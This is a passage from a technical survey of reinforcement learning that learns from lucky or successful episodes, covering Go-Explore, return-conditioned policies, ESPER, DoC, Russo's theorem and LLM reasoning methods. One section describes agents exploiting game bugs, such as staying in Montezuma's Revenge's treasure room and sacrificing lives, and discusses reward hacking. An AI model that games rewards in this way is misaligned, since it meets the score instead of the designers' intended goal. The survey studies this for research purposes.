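Loading saved states also greatly reduces computation. In 2019, runs with domain knowledge took an average of 58 million frames to solve the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Ecoffet and colleagues calculated that replaying each route from the start would have raised this to about 1.5 billion.

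Go-Explore replaces a cell's record only with a better one, much as episodic control updates its table. This is safe in a deterministic simulator but causes problems when the agent has to repeat the recorded actions in a less predictable environment.

### Practicing backward from the end

At this point, Go-Explore has long lists of button presses that fail as soon as anything in the game changes. The second stage, *robustification*, trains a neural network to cope with such changes. Training and testing use *sticky actions*, which make the game repeat the agent's previous action 25% of the time, as in the SAIL experiments. This is somewhat like a human player pressing a button too late. The agent must also wait a random number of frames, up to 30, at the start of the game.

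Training follows the backward algorithm, which Salimans and Chen published in 2018. It starts the agent near the end of a recorded episode, called the demonstration, and runs PPO from there until the agent does at least as well as the demonstration. Then it moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats until the agent can play from the beginning. In the maze, the agent would first learn to open the door from the next square with the key in hand, then from further away, and only later to fetch the key. This keeps a reward within reach at every stage, even if PPO would learn almost nothing from attempting the whole task at once. In the 2019 experiments, the starting point could move back once 10% of attempts matched the demonstration.

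PPO maximizes the agent's own return and doesn't require it to take the recorded actions, so the policy can skip detours in the demonstration and outscore it. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues added some self-imitation learning. While 256 parallel copies of the agent played the Atari game, 16 others replayed the demonstrations.

In 2019, only 40% of attempts to robustify a single demonstration of the first level of Montezuma's Revenge succeeded. Ecoffet and colleagues then gave each training run ten demonstrations from separate searches, and all five runs succeeded. Each episode started from a randomly chosen demonstration, and a run counted as successful once the agent could match any one of the ten from the beginning.

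With a single demonstration, one passage that is hard to repeat under sticky actions can block all further progress, while ten demonstrations give the agent other routes. If each demonstration had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one of the ten would work 99.4% of the time, which is enough to explain the result. The agent may also have learned useful skills from demonstrations that it never fully matched.

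The highest-scoring demonstration isn't always the best one to learn from. Salimans and Chen used a human demonstration that scored 71,500 points but did not finish the third level, and their best policy reached 74,500. Go-Explore's demonstrations with domain knowledge scored only 35,200 to 51,900 points, but all of them finished the third level. Later levels are nearly identical to the third, so the 2019 policies trained on these demonstrations solved about 50 levels and averaged 666,474 points.

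### Scores on Atari and on a robot arm

The 2021 version reached the following average scores with sticky actions:

| Game | Best earlier agent | Average human | Go-Explore | Go-Explore with domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

The score of 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge beat the human world record of 1.2 million, and it would have been higher without the limit on playing time. With no limit, one agent frequently passed 40 million. The maximum score on Pitfall is about 112,000. The choice of cells mattered a great deal in that game. The 2019 search, using the fixed 11-by-8 image, visited about 22 rooms and found no treasure.

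Go-Explore beat the best earlier agent on ten of eleven difficult games and tied on Freeway, where both reached the maximum. It averaged 2,281 on Venture. On several games, the final policy did much better than the episodes it had learned from, but on Gravitar the score fell from 13,385 in the search to 7,588 after robustification. Some moves in the Gravitar episodes may have been impossible to repeat under sticky actions. However, we should expect some drop, because the search score is an average of each search's best result, while the score after robustification is an average over ordinary test games.

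Comparing Go-Explore with other reinforcement learning agents is not entirely even, because most of them had to deal with chance throughout training, whereas Go-Explore searched a deterministic game and could load saved states. For most games, it used 30 billion frames, not counting those it skipped by loading: ten searches of 2 billion frames each, plus 10 billion frames of robustification. Agent57, an agent from the same period that relied on exploration bonuses, used 100 billion. Go-Explore scored higher on seven of the eleven games, even though Agent57 was tested without sticky actions. On Pitfall, Agent57 scored higher, with 18,756.

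In the robot experiment, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, two of them behind latched doors. It received a reward only when the object was on the right shelf. PPO alone found no rewards in a billion frames. PPO with a count-based bonus found none in 2 billion, although the bonus used the same cells as Go-Explore. In 18 of these 20 runs, the count for grasping the object was at most a tenth of the count for touching it, which suggests derailment, meaning that the arm had discovered the grasp but could not reliably get back to it.

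Go-Explore's search found successful episodes for every shelf within 20 million frames. Robustification then succeeded in 198 of 200 training runs (99%). A run counted as successful if its policy placed the object correctly more than 98.5% of the time over a sustained period. During this stage, the arm had extra time after each success and lost a point if it took the object off the shelf again, so getting the object onto the shelf for a moment was not enough.

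### Returning with a policy

Many environments don't allow saved states to be loaded, so policy-based Go-Explore trains a policy to travel to a given cell. In early tests, distant cells were too hard to reach directly, so the agent follows the stored route one cell at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching each intermediate cell, or one slightly further along the route, and 3 for reaching the final cell. PPO trains the policy, with sticky actions present from the start.

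Early on, the agent gets past a difficult obstacle only through a rare series of random actions, so it has few successes to learn from. SIL helps it learn more from them by having 16 of its 256 parallel copies replay stored routes.

Go-Explore also limits derailment by exploring more only when the agent is stuck. Once the agent has taken longer than the stored route did to reach the next cell, its actions gradually become more random. The algorithm makes the action probabilities more equal by dividing the network's action scores by a number that starts at 1 and grows to 2 after 100 extra steps and 5 after 200. The number returns to 1 when the agent reaches the next cell.

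After reaching a cell, the agent explores with random actions half the time and uses its policy to pursue further goals the other half. The policy discovered about four times as many new cells as random actions did, because the agent could reuse skills such as getting past an obstacle.

With domain knowledge, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall. Both scores are far below those of the version that loads saved states, but well above those of the best earlier agents. The results show that returning before exploring is useful even when the agent can't load saved states. SIL's share of the gain is unclear because Ecoffet and colleagues did not report the same agent without it.

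### A lucky run across the highway

Loading saved states makes lucky episodes much easier to find. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that must cross a busy highway. It could take a distant overpass, which is safe but slow, or run through the traffic, which no policy can do reliably.

Suppose there are ten lanes, and the robot has a 50% chance of getting across each one. It would survive the whole crossing once in 1,024 attempts. With saved states, it can keep each lane it has crossed and retry only the next one, so it needs about 20 attempts in total. Once it reaches the other side, the replacement rule discards the overpass route because the run through traffic is shorter, leaving a single lucky episode in the archive as the best way to cross.

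Filtered cloning would train the robot to run into traffic. The backward algorithm instead tests the route under new conditions. The robot succeeds half the time with one lane left, a quarter of the time with two and an eighth of the time with three. With four lanes left, it succeeds about 6% of the time, below the 10% that the 2019 version required, so the starting point stops moving back. The robot can't switch to the overpass from there because its time limit is only slightly longer than the demonstration. Robustification removes the lucky route in this case, but it may leave the robot with no working policy.

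If the last lane were the only dangerous one, the robot would succeed 50% of the time and pass the test, so training could leave it on this risky route. PPO would prefer the overpass if the robot tried it often enough, but the robot might never reach it while practicing along the demonstration. The 2021 version partly addresses this by starting some Atari episodes at the normal beginning of the game, with the full time limit. This helps only if ordinary exploration can find the safer route.

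The policy-based version is less prone to this problem because it has to cross every lane again each time it returns. It could also measure how often it reaches each cell and keep the old route until the new one is reliable. For the version that loads saved states, proposed safeguards include giving robustification a wider choice of demonstrations and running many searches to see which routes recur. Ecoffet and colleagues left these safeguards for future work because unrepeatable luck was not a major obstacle in their experiments, although Atari games are a fairly easy test of this.

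Robustification may also fail for reasons other than a lucky episode. In 2019, the best Pitfall episodes found with domain knowledge scored about 70,000 points, and all five attempts to robustify one of them failed. Ecoffet and colleagues suspected that this was because Pitfall has rooms that look alike but need to be crossed in opposite directions, and an agent that starts in the middle of a demonstration has no memory of the rooms before it. Robustification succeeded with shorter episodes that scored about 35,800 points, and the resulting policies averaged 59,494.

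### The treasure room curse and the sacrificed lives

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge ends in a treasure room, and the game normally moves the player out after a short time. A specific sequence of actions triggers a little-known bug, the "treasure room curse", that lets the player stay indefinitely and keep collecting gems worth 1,000 points each. In the 2019 experiments without domain knowledge, 57 of 100 searches solved the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring episode used the bug.

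Ecoffet and colleagues removed these episodes before robustification. Because the curse prevents the agent from leaving the level, they discarded every episode that had not reached the highest level in its archive, then chose the highest-scoring episode from the rest. This rule required them to notice the bug and to know the level number, which the search did not use. When the search used domain knowledge, none of the highest-scoring episodes triggered the bug, because the search gave much more weight to cells in the highest level it had reached.

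Nobody tried to robustify a cursed episode, but there is little reason to expect that doing so would have removed the bug. The backward algorithm would start the agent inside the cursed room, where it only has to collect gems. As the starting point moved earlier in the episode, the agent would have to trigger the curse itself despite sticky actions. If it managed this even occasionally, PPO would reinforce the behavior for its high return. Robustification would remove the bug only if the trigger needed timing too exact to repeat, so a bug that was easier to trigger would remain.

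Sticky actions did not prevent a second exploit. Losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge does not reduce the score, and it puts the character back where it entered the room. The policy-based agent learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to the entrance faster. As a result, it often reached the treasure room on its last life, when a bug in the Atari software prevents the player from advancing to the next level. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed this by ending the episode at the first death.

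In Pitfall, the agent could use death in a similar way. If it enters a room from the right and dies, it reappears on the left, skipping everything in between. In 2019, the researchers deliberately let episodes continue after a death, which kept this shortcut available. Whether such a trick counts as an exploit depends on what the designers want, which can't be inferred from the score alone.

Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that Go-Explore could make reward hacking less common, because designers can reward only the finished task instead of adding points for partial progress, which agents often exploit. This may well help with the robot arm, where the only positive reward comes from placing the object correctly. It would not have prevented the treasure room curse, because the points there came from the game's own scoring.

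### Language models that search without training

*Intelligent Go-Explore* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2024) uses GPT-4 to make the decisions that the original Go-Explore left to fixed rules and random actions. The model picks the most promising state from a list of archived ones, chooses the next actions, and judges which new states are interesting enough to keep. The environment still restores the chosen state.

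They tested this on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, and on two kinds of text-based world. Replacing one of the model's decisions at a time shows how much each of them contributes:

| Version | Game of 24 | BabyAI, placing one object next to another | TextWorld, cooking game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 makes all decisions | 100% | 84% | 92% |
| Random choice of actions | 68% | 24% | 0% |
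| Random choice of state | 96% | 48% | 76% |
| Archive keeps every state | 93% | 64% | 64% |
| Original Go-Explore | 38% | 4% | 0% |

Choosing actions well mattered most. Choosing where to return made little difference in the Game of 24, which takes only three moves, but a large difference in the longer tasks. The original method does badly partly because it was allowed so few steps (250 in BabyAI), while its Atari searches used billions of frames. The two text-world columns come from only 25 trials each, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

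Intelligent Go-Explore doesn't change the model's weights, so a lucky success solves one task without making the model more likely to succeed again, on that task or the next. That would require training the model on the solutions, which Lu and colleagues suggest as future work.

*Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) extends the search with a method called GLoW. The paper compares its design with that of XTX, an earlier agent that returns to a state by imitating stored episodes and then explores with DQN and a curiosity reward. In GLoW, a language model chooses the state using a summary of the whole search. The agent then makes several attempts from that state and updates a second, local summary after each one. The repeated attempts help the agent judge an action by more than one outcome.

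### Returning to a point in a chain of reasoning

Language models trained with reinforcement learning can use the same idea. Returning to an earlier state is easy because the state is the text so far, so the model can continue from any earlier point as often as needed.

Zheng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore*, use this to find out which parts of a mathematical solution matter. Their method, FR3E, has the model write a complete answer and finds the points where the policy entropy was highest. It cuts the answer at these points and samples several new continuations from each. The share of correct continuations, $V(S_j)$, estimates the value of the text up to point $j$. Each continuation then gets the advantage

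$$A' = \alpha_j\,\big(r - V(S_j)\big), \qquad \alpha_j = e^{-(V(S_j) - V(S_{j-1}))},$$

where $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the success rate rises from 25% to 75% between two points, $\alpha_j$ is 0.61, so the model learns more cautiously from a stretch that is already going well. If the rate falls from 75% to 25%, $\alpha_j$ is 1.65 and the updates are larger.

Zheng and colleagues compared FR3E with an improved form of GRPO on three models. The averages cover eight mathematics benchmarks, including AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems:

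| Model | Average, GRPO | Average, FR3E | AIME24, GRPO | AIME24, FR3E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.5% | 60.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.3% | 57.3% | 22.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.5% | 65.6% | 34.1% | 40.2% |

The gains are modest, and the two methods used different amounts of computation because FR3E generates many partial answers instead of whole ones. Zheng and colleagues also found that entropy stayed higher under FR3E, so the model kept trying different approaches for longer.

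FR3E uses Go-Explore's return step, but it trains on new continuations, both correct and incorrect, instead of imitating its best episodes. If the model reached a correct answer through a lucky guess, most new continuations from the same point will fail, and $V(S_j)$ will be low. Faulty reasoning that reliably ends in the right answer would still get full credit.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) comes closer to the backward algorithm. Its method, PrefixRL, is for problems that a model almost never solves. It samples many answers from the base model and keeps the correct ones. During training, the model receives the beginning of a stored solution, the prefix, and has to complete it. A longer prefix makes the problem easier, just as a later starting point did in Montezuma's Revenge.

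For example, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight answers has less than a 1% chance of including a correct one, so the model usually learns nothing from GRPO. If a prefix raises the success rate to 30%, that chance rises to 94%.

On hard reasoning problems, PrefixRL reached the same training reward twice as fast as the strongest alternative, which fine-tuned the model on the stored solutions before applying reinforcement learning. This comparison includes the compute used to find the solutions. PrefixRL also tripled the final training reward, and the improvement carried over to benchmarks outside the training data. It also worked when the stored solutions came from a different family of models.

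The alternative to PrefixRL copies whole solutions, including any lucky or faulty steps. PrefixRL starts the model from a stored prefix and trains on what the model writes next, so a step in the prefix does not become more likely just because it once preceded a correct answer.

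## Gambling and bandit tasks where the best episodes are lucky

The games and simulators in the SIL and Go-Explore experiments contain little chance, so a high-scoring episode was usually worth repeating. In 2022, several research groups studied tasks where it isn't. Some of these tasks consist of a single decision, so it is possible to calculate exactly what an agent learns by copying its best episodes. Most of this work concerns *offline* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes. Because it can't try anything new, it never finds out that an action that worked once usually fails.

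Russo's 2026 theorem is more favorable to imitation. Under it, copying successes is a safe but cautious way to improve a policy, provided that "success" means what the designers want. The gambling tasks show why the two lines of work are compatible.

### A safe option and two losing gambles

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe an agent that chooses once among three actions. The recorded data comes from choosing at random:

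| Action | Payoff | Average payoff | Share of all episodes | Share of episodes with a return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | Sometimes positive, sometimes negative | −5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Safe option | Always 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. The small gamble returns 1 half the time and the safe option always does, so the small gamble's share of these episodes is

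$$\frac{\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac13 \times 0 + \tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 \times 1} = \frac13.$$

An agent that clones the episodes with a return of 1 will take the small gamble a third of the time and average −0.17, although it could get 1 every time. A looser filter can lower the average further. If the large gamble also wins half the time and the filter keeps every episode with a positive return, each gamble makes up a quarter of the data, and the cloned policy averages about −1.4.

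Paster and colleagues were mainly concerned with *return-conditioned* policies, which apply the same filter in a less obvious way. During training, the policy receives the return of the episode as an extra input and learns to predict the action:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, g)\Big],$$

where $g$ is the return. Afterwards, the user enters a high target for $g$, and the policy produces the actions that usually came before such a return. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021. It reads the history of states and actions along with the return still to be earned, which shrinks as rewards come in. Such a policy trains on all episodes, but when the user asks for a return of 1, its ideal answer is the same as that of a policy cloned only from episodes with that return.

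More data only makes the estimate of one third more precise, because one third is the true share of the small gamble among episodes that return 1, and the policy learns to match that share. The gamble's losses are in the data, but they are labeled −6, so they don't affect what the policy does when the user asks for 1.

An on-policy method would learn from the losses. Random choice averages −2.17 in this task. With that as the baseline, the average advantage is −0.33 for the small gamble and +3.17 for the safe option, so REINFORCE would immediately start moving toward the safe option.

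### Labeling episodes with an average

Paster and colleagues propose replacing each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. The grouping must depend only on what the agent did, not on how chance events turned out. In the gambling task, this gives one group per action, with average returns of −5, −2.5 and 1. If the user then asks for a return of 1, only the safe option matches.

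In longer tasks, the method, called ESPER, has to learn the groups. One neural network assigns episodes to groups and is trained to make the agent's actions easy to predict from the group label. A second network predicts the next state, and the first is penalized whenever the group label improves that prediction. If a group contained only lucky episodes, its label would reveal that the next chance event would turn out well, so the penalty breaks up such groups. ESPER then calculates the average return of each group and trains an ordinary return-conditioned policy on these averages.

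The penalty follows from a theorem. With unlimited data, a policy of this kind reliably reaches a goal if and only if knowing that an episode reached the goal doesn't change the odds of any state transition, given everything that happened before. A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling task, because knowing that the return was 1 raises the small gamble's chance of having won from 50% to 100%.

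Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on two larger tasks as well. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. Half of the data comes from a player who just stacks pieces there and hopes. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent wins by building a tile worth 128, and new tiles appear at random. The comparison includes conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns action values from the same recorded data and is deliberately pessimistic about actions that are rare in it. The best possible average is 1 in every task:

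| Task | Return-conditioned | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two different figures for the return-conditioned policy in Connect Four. The lower figure is probably right, because a version with a simpler network scored 0.24. In 2048, training on all 5 million frames instead of 5% of them did not improve the return-conditioned policy, but it moved ESPER's results closer to the requested returns.

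ESPER depends on predicting the next state reasonably well, and its two competing networks can be sensitive to their settings. It also does nothing about exploits, because their high average return would give their group a high label.

### Separating choices from chance

In *Dichotomy of Control*, Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found a flaw in the original proof of ESPER's theorem, which Paster and colleagues then corrected. The first version required the label to be independent of chance given only the latest state, but the guarantee requires independence given the whole history. Yang and colleagues also object to using the average return as the label, because two very different behaviors can have the same average and a policy conditioned on it may mix them.

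Their own method, also called Dichotomy of Control (DoC), conditions on a learned summary $z$ of what happens later in the episode. The summary may contain information about the agent's future actions but not about luck. Yang and colleagues express this with *mutual information*, which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if they are independent:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0,$$

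where $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state. Once the history and the action are known, $z$ must reveal nothing more about the next reward or state. To use the policy, DoC samples many values of $z$, estimates the average return for each one and picks the best. If training satisfies the constraints exactly, the estimated average equals the return that the policy really gets.

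The first test was a *bandit*, a task with a single decision among options called arms. The good arm gives a reward of 1 with 90% probability and the bad arm with 10% probability, but the recorded player chose the good arm only 10% of the time. Each arm therefore accounts for half of the successes, since 0.1 × 0.9 equals 0.9 × 0.1. Filtered cloning and return conditioning chose each arm half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. DoC came close to the best possible average of 0.9, and it did similarly well at other settings of these probabilities.

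In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a grid and sometimes slides sideways. Yang and colleagues recorded only 100 episodes and replaced some of the player's moves with random ones. With 30% random moves, the Decision Transformer did about as well as DoC. With 70% random moves, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than cloning all the episodes, while DoC still learned a reasonable policy. DoC also did better on simulated robots with added noise, particularly on harder ones such as Humanoid.

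### When asking for a high return works

Return conditioning can find the best policy under certain conditions, which Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, set out in a theorem. The data must contain episodes with the target return, the environment must be nearly deterministic, and the target must go down by exactly the reward received at each step. Then

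$$\text{target} - \text{actual average return} \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the chance of an unexpected outcome at each step, $\alpha$ is the share of episodes that reach the target and $H$ is the number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

If $\epsilon$ is zero, the policy achieves its target, but even a little randomness is enough to make the guarantee useless. With ten-step episodes, a 0.1% chance of a surprise at each step, and a target that 1% of recorded episodes reached, the bound is 10.2, which exceeds the highest possible return of 10. Rare targets are the most dangerous because luck can account for a large share of the episodes that reach them.

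The bound reflects real failures, as two of the paper's examples show. In one, a safe action always pays $1-\epsilon$ and a gamble pays 1 with probability $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.01, a policy asked for a return of 1 always gambles and averages 0.01 instead of 0.99. Asking for 0.99 would fix this. In the other example, which has the same structure as the DoC bandit, the only possible returns are 0 and 1, so no target gives the best policy.

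Brandfonbrener and colleagues also show that the approach can fail even when luck plays no part. Return conditioning learns from whole episodes, so it needs at least some that were good from beginning to end. They construct a deterministic task with four states in which getting such episodes takes around $10^{H/2}$ attempts, where $H$ is the number of steps, or 10 billion for a task of 20 steps. Methods that learn action values need only the individual steps. For example, suppose some recorded episodes in the maze reach the key but never the door, and others start with the key and open the door. A value-based method can join the two halves, which researchers call *stitching*. Return conditioning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data, and neither can DoC.

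On standard benchmarks, value-based methods were clearly better at guiding a simulated ant through mazes, where the recorded behavior was erratic. The Decision Transformer did best on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen and the data contained only 25 human demonstrations. The value-based methods improved with 5,000 demonstrations. Filtered cloning on the top few percent of episodes has nearly the same guarantees as return conditioning, but it doesn't use the rest of the data.

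Asking the agent for a higher return than any in the dataset doesn't work either. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that actual returns follow the target return up to about the highest in the dataset, then drop sharply beyond it.

One experiment with noise looks more encouraging but provides little evidence about learning from lucky episodes. *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) found that, with good training data, moderate random noise in the actions hurt the Decision Transformer about as much as it hurt CQL. However, the noise was present only during testing, so the training data had no episodes that succeeded because of it.

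### Several goals at once

Imitation can also worsen a policy that serves several goals when the agent relabels episodes that missed their goal, as in the hindsight method of Dai and colleagues. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) shows that imitating relabeled episodes amounts to two steps. The first pools the actions the agent took while pursuing all its goals. The second makes an action more likely for a given goal if it often led to that goal. The second step always improves the policy, but the first can worsen it by a larger amount.

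Suppose an agent pursues goals X and Y equally often. Action 1 leads to X 60% of the time and to Y 40% of the time, and action 2 does the reverse. The agent starts with the best policy, taking action 1 for X and action 2 for Y, so it succeeds 60% of the time. It then relabels each episode with the goal it reached and imitates the relabeled episodes. Of those that ended at X, 60% used action 1 and 40% got there by luck with action 2, so the agent learns to take action 1 for X only 60% of the time. Its success rate falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, and stays there in further rounds.

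This is a loss of 13%, which happens to match the figure in a separate example by Eysenbach and colleagues. They also prove that in some tasks the policy gets worse with every round. Their correction trains a second policy on the pooled actions, ignoring the goals, and divides the policy trained with goals by it. The ratio measures how much each action helps with a goal, and the agent uses it to adjust its previous policy for that goal. With this correction, the agent would continue to play perfectly in the example with X and Y.

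On an existing set of goal-reaching benchmarks, this correction improved results by a median of only 3%. The median improvement was 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues made some actions much more common than others, and 62% when they did the same with goals. They suspect the original benchmarks were accidentally easy because their data was close to uniform.

With a single goal, there is nothing to pool, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that exact updates then lead to the best policy. Russo's theorem applies to the same setting.

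### One round as a cautious step

Russo considers tasks that end in either success or failure. He proves that one exact round of imitating successes solves a *trust-region* problem, which means finding the largest improvement that doesn't take the policy too far from the old one. TRPO, the method that PPO approximates, is of this type. The quantity to maximize is

$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a),$$

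where $d(s)$ is the number of times the old policy $\pi_0$ visits state $s$ in an average episode, and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage under the old policy. $L$ estimates the improvement on the assumption that the new policy visits the same states as the old one. The limit on the size of the step is

$$\sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)(s) \;\le\; \sum_s d^+(s)\, I(s),$$

where $d^+(s)$ counts visits in successful episodes only. The *chi-squared divergence* measures how far the policy has moved:

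$$\chi^2\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)(s) = \sum_a \frac{\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_0(a \mid s)\big)^2}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}.$$

Russo calls $I(s)$ the *action-influence*. It is the variance of the success rates $Q(s,a)$ of the actions available in state $s$, divided by the square of their mean, with each action weighted by how often the old policy chooses it. It is zero if all actions succeed equally often or if the policy always takes the same action.

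Here the data determines the size of the step, whereas in TRPO a person chooses it. Russo also proves that three quantities are equal in every state: the average advantage of the new policy's actions divided by the old success rate, the distance the policy moves, and the action-influence. The success rates of the policy's actions therefore limit how far it moves.

Russo's two slot machines from earlier have success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, and the agent starts by choosing each arm half the time. The mean success rate is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the action-influence is (0.005/0.5)², or 0.0001. After one round, the agent chooses the better arm 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.50005. That is a relative improvement of 0.0001, as the theorem requires, and 1% of the distance to the best possible rate of 0.505. At the junction in the maze, where the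 turns succeeded 20% and 10% of the time, the action-influence is 0.11, and one round raises the success rate by 11%.

Brun and Sun's formula shows how slowly this continues. Each exact round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Closing half the gap takes 55 rounds, and closing 90% of it takes 148. Any method needs tens of thousands of plays to tell two such similar arms apart, but one that compares their average rewards can then switch to the better arm immediately.

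The chi-squared limit is especially restrictive when the new policy favors rare actions. Suppose the old policy takes some action once in 10,000 times. If the divergence may not exceed 1, the new policy can take that action at most about 1% of the time. With the same limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old policy, which some related methods use, it could take the action about 16% of the time. The chi-squared limit does little to stop the new policy from dropping an action, whereas TRPO's limit penalizes a policy for dropping actions that the old one took.

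Because the three quantities are equal, the distance between the old and new policies indicates how much the new one has improved. Developers can calculate this distance from the successful episodes they already have, without running the new policy.

### A good filter and a bad one

Some of the failures in the gambling tasks are only slow improvements, which are consistent with Russo's guarantee. In the gambling task, the recorded player averaged −2.17, and cloning the episodes with a return of 1 raised this to −0.17. Actions with higher average payoffs also reach that return more often (0%, 50% and 100% of the time), so the filter favors better actions. If the agent could collect fresh data with each new policy and apply the same filter, it would average 0.30 after the second round and 0.61 after the third. In the DoC bandit, the recorded player averaged 0.18, the first round of imitation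 raises this to 0.50, and the next two would raise it to 0.82 and 0.89. Offline methods stop after the first round because they can't collect new episodes.

Other filters make the agent worse. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a 1% chance of 100 and a certain 10, much like the lottery in the section on SIL. An agent that chooses each half the time averages 5.5. If it clones only the episodes with a return of 100, it will always gamble and average 1.

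Russo's theorem rules out this outcome only if the chance of success matches the objective. When rewards are not binary, he recommends scaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 and labeling each episode a success with probability equal to its scaled return. In the example, the agent would always label a return of 100 a success and would label a return of 10 a success one time in ten. The gamble then succeeds 1% of the time and the certain payoff 10% of the time. After one round, the agent takes the certain payoff 91% of the time and averages a return of 9.2.

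A return threshold replaces this label with a different one, which Russo calls a *proxy*. He gives an exact formula for the effect in each state:

$$\frac{\text{gain with the proxy}}{\text{gain with the true objective}} = \sqrt{\frac{\tilde I(s)}{I(s)}} \times \text{correlation}\big(A, \tilde A\big),$$

where the tilde marks quantities calculated from the proxy, and the gain is the average advantage of the new policy's actions on the true objective. The square root is large if the proxy distinguishes sharply between actions. The correlation is high if it ranks them in the same way as the objective. In the example, the action-influence is 1 for the proxy and 0.67 for the true objective, and the correlation is −1 because the proxy favors the worse action. The ratio is −1.22, so the proxy turns a gain of 3.7 into a loss of 4.5.

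Russo uses a bandit with 100 arms to show that a proxy can also help. One special arm pays close to 0.9 nearly every time. The other 99 average 0.5, with payoffs that often fall near 0 or 1, and some of them are more volatile than others. The agent starts by choosing all arms equally often, so it picks the special arm 1% of the time and averages 0.504. Calculating from the payoff distributions that Russo specifies gives these results for one exact round:

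| What counts as a success | Special arm succeeds | Other arms succeed, on average | New share of the special arm | New average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled return (true objective) | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payoff above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payoff above 0.9 | 58% | 21% | 2.7% | 0.511 |
| Payoff above 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 works better than the true objective because the special arm almost always passes it and the others usually don't. Above about 0.97, the special arm is less likely to pass than a typical other arm, and training favors volatile arms. At 0.99, the most volatile arms pass 14% of the time and the least volatile 3%, although both average 0.5. The agent ends up with a lower average than it had before training.

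It is hard to know in advance where a threshold stops helping, because this depends on how each action's payoffs are distributed. Developers can find out by running the new policy and measuring its average return. They can't tell from the distance between the old and new policies, because a bad proxy can move the policy a long way in the wrong direction.

### States that the successful episodes rarely visited

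Even with the right success test, the guarantee covers only exact imitation. Real training uses a limited number of episodes and a neural network that fits them imperfectly. Russo proves a bound for the second problem:

$$\big|\text{actual success rate} - \text{exact success rate}\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{M\Delta/2}.$$

$\Delta$ is the remaining error in predicting the actions taken in successful episodes. As used in the proof, $M$ is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the exact new policy visits a state to how often successful episodes visited it.

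The two can differ greatly because successful episodes also include favorable chance events, which the new policy can't copy. Suppose an agent has to cross thin ice to reach a prize. The ice holds one time in ten, and the agent then always succeeds. If the ice breaks, the agent falls into the water and picks at random from 100 moves, only one of which leads to the prize. In 1,000 attempts, there would be about 100 successes without a fall and 9 after one, so falls occur in only about 8% of the successful episodes. The new policy will still fall through the ice in 90% of its attempts.

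Exact imitation would learn the one move that works in the water and succeed every time. A real network has to learn that move from nine examples and then rely on it in nearly every episode. Here $M$ is 10.9, so with a prediction error $\Delta$ of 0.01, the success rate could be off by up to 23 percentage points. In a deterministic environment, such as ordinary text generation, $M$ is 1 and the limit is 7 points.

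Small samples can also send the policy in the wrong direction. If the agent plays Russo's two-armed bandit 1,000 times, it gets about 500 successes, of which 252 or 253 come from the better arm on average. The standard deviation of that number is about 11, so about 40% of the time the worse arm has more successes and the agent shifts toward it.

Over repeated rounds, sampling errors can become permanent. Brun and Sun's proof of convergence relies on exact updates, under which an action that sometimes succeeds always keeps some probability. But if an action has a probability of 1%, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of not containing it. A policy that copied such a batch exactly would never try that action again. Russo notes that nothing in the method forces the agent to explore, so progress could stall if the policy settles too early on a few actions.

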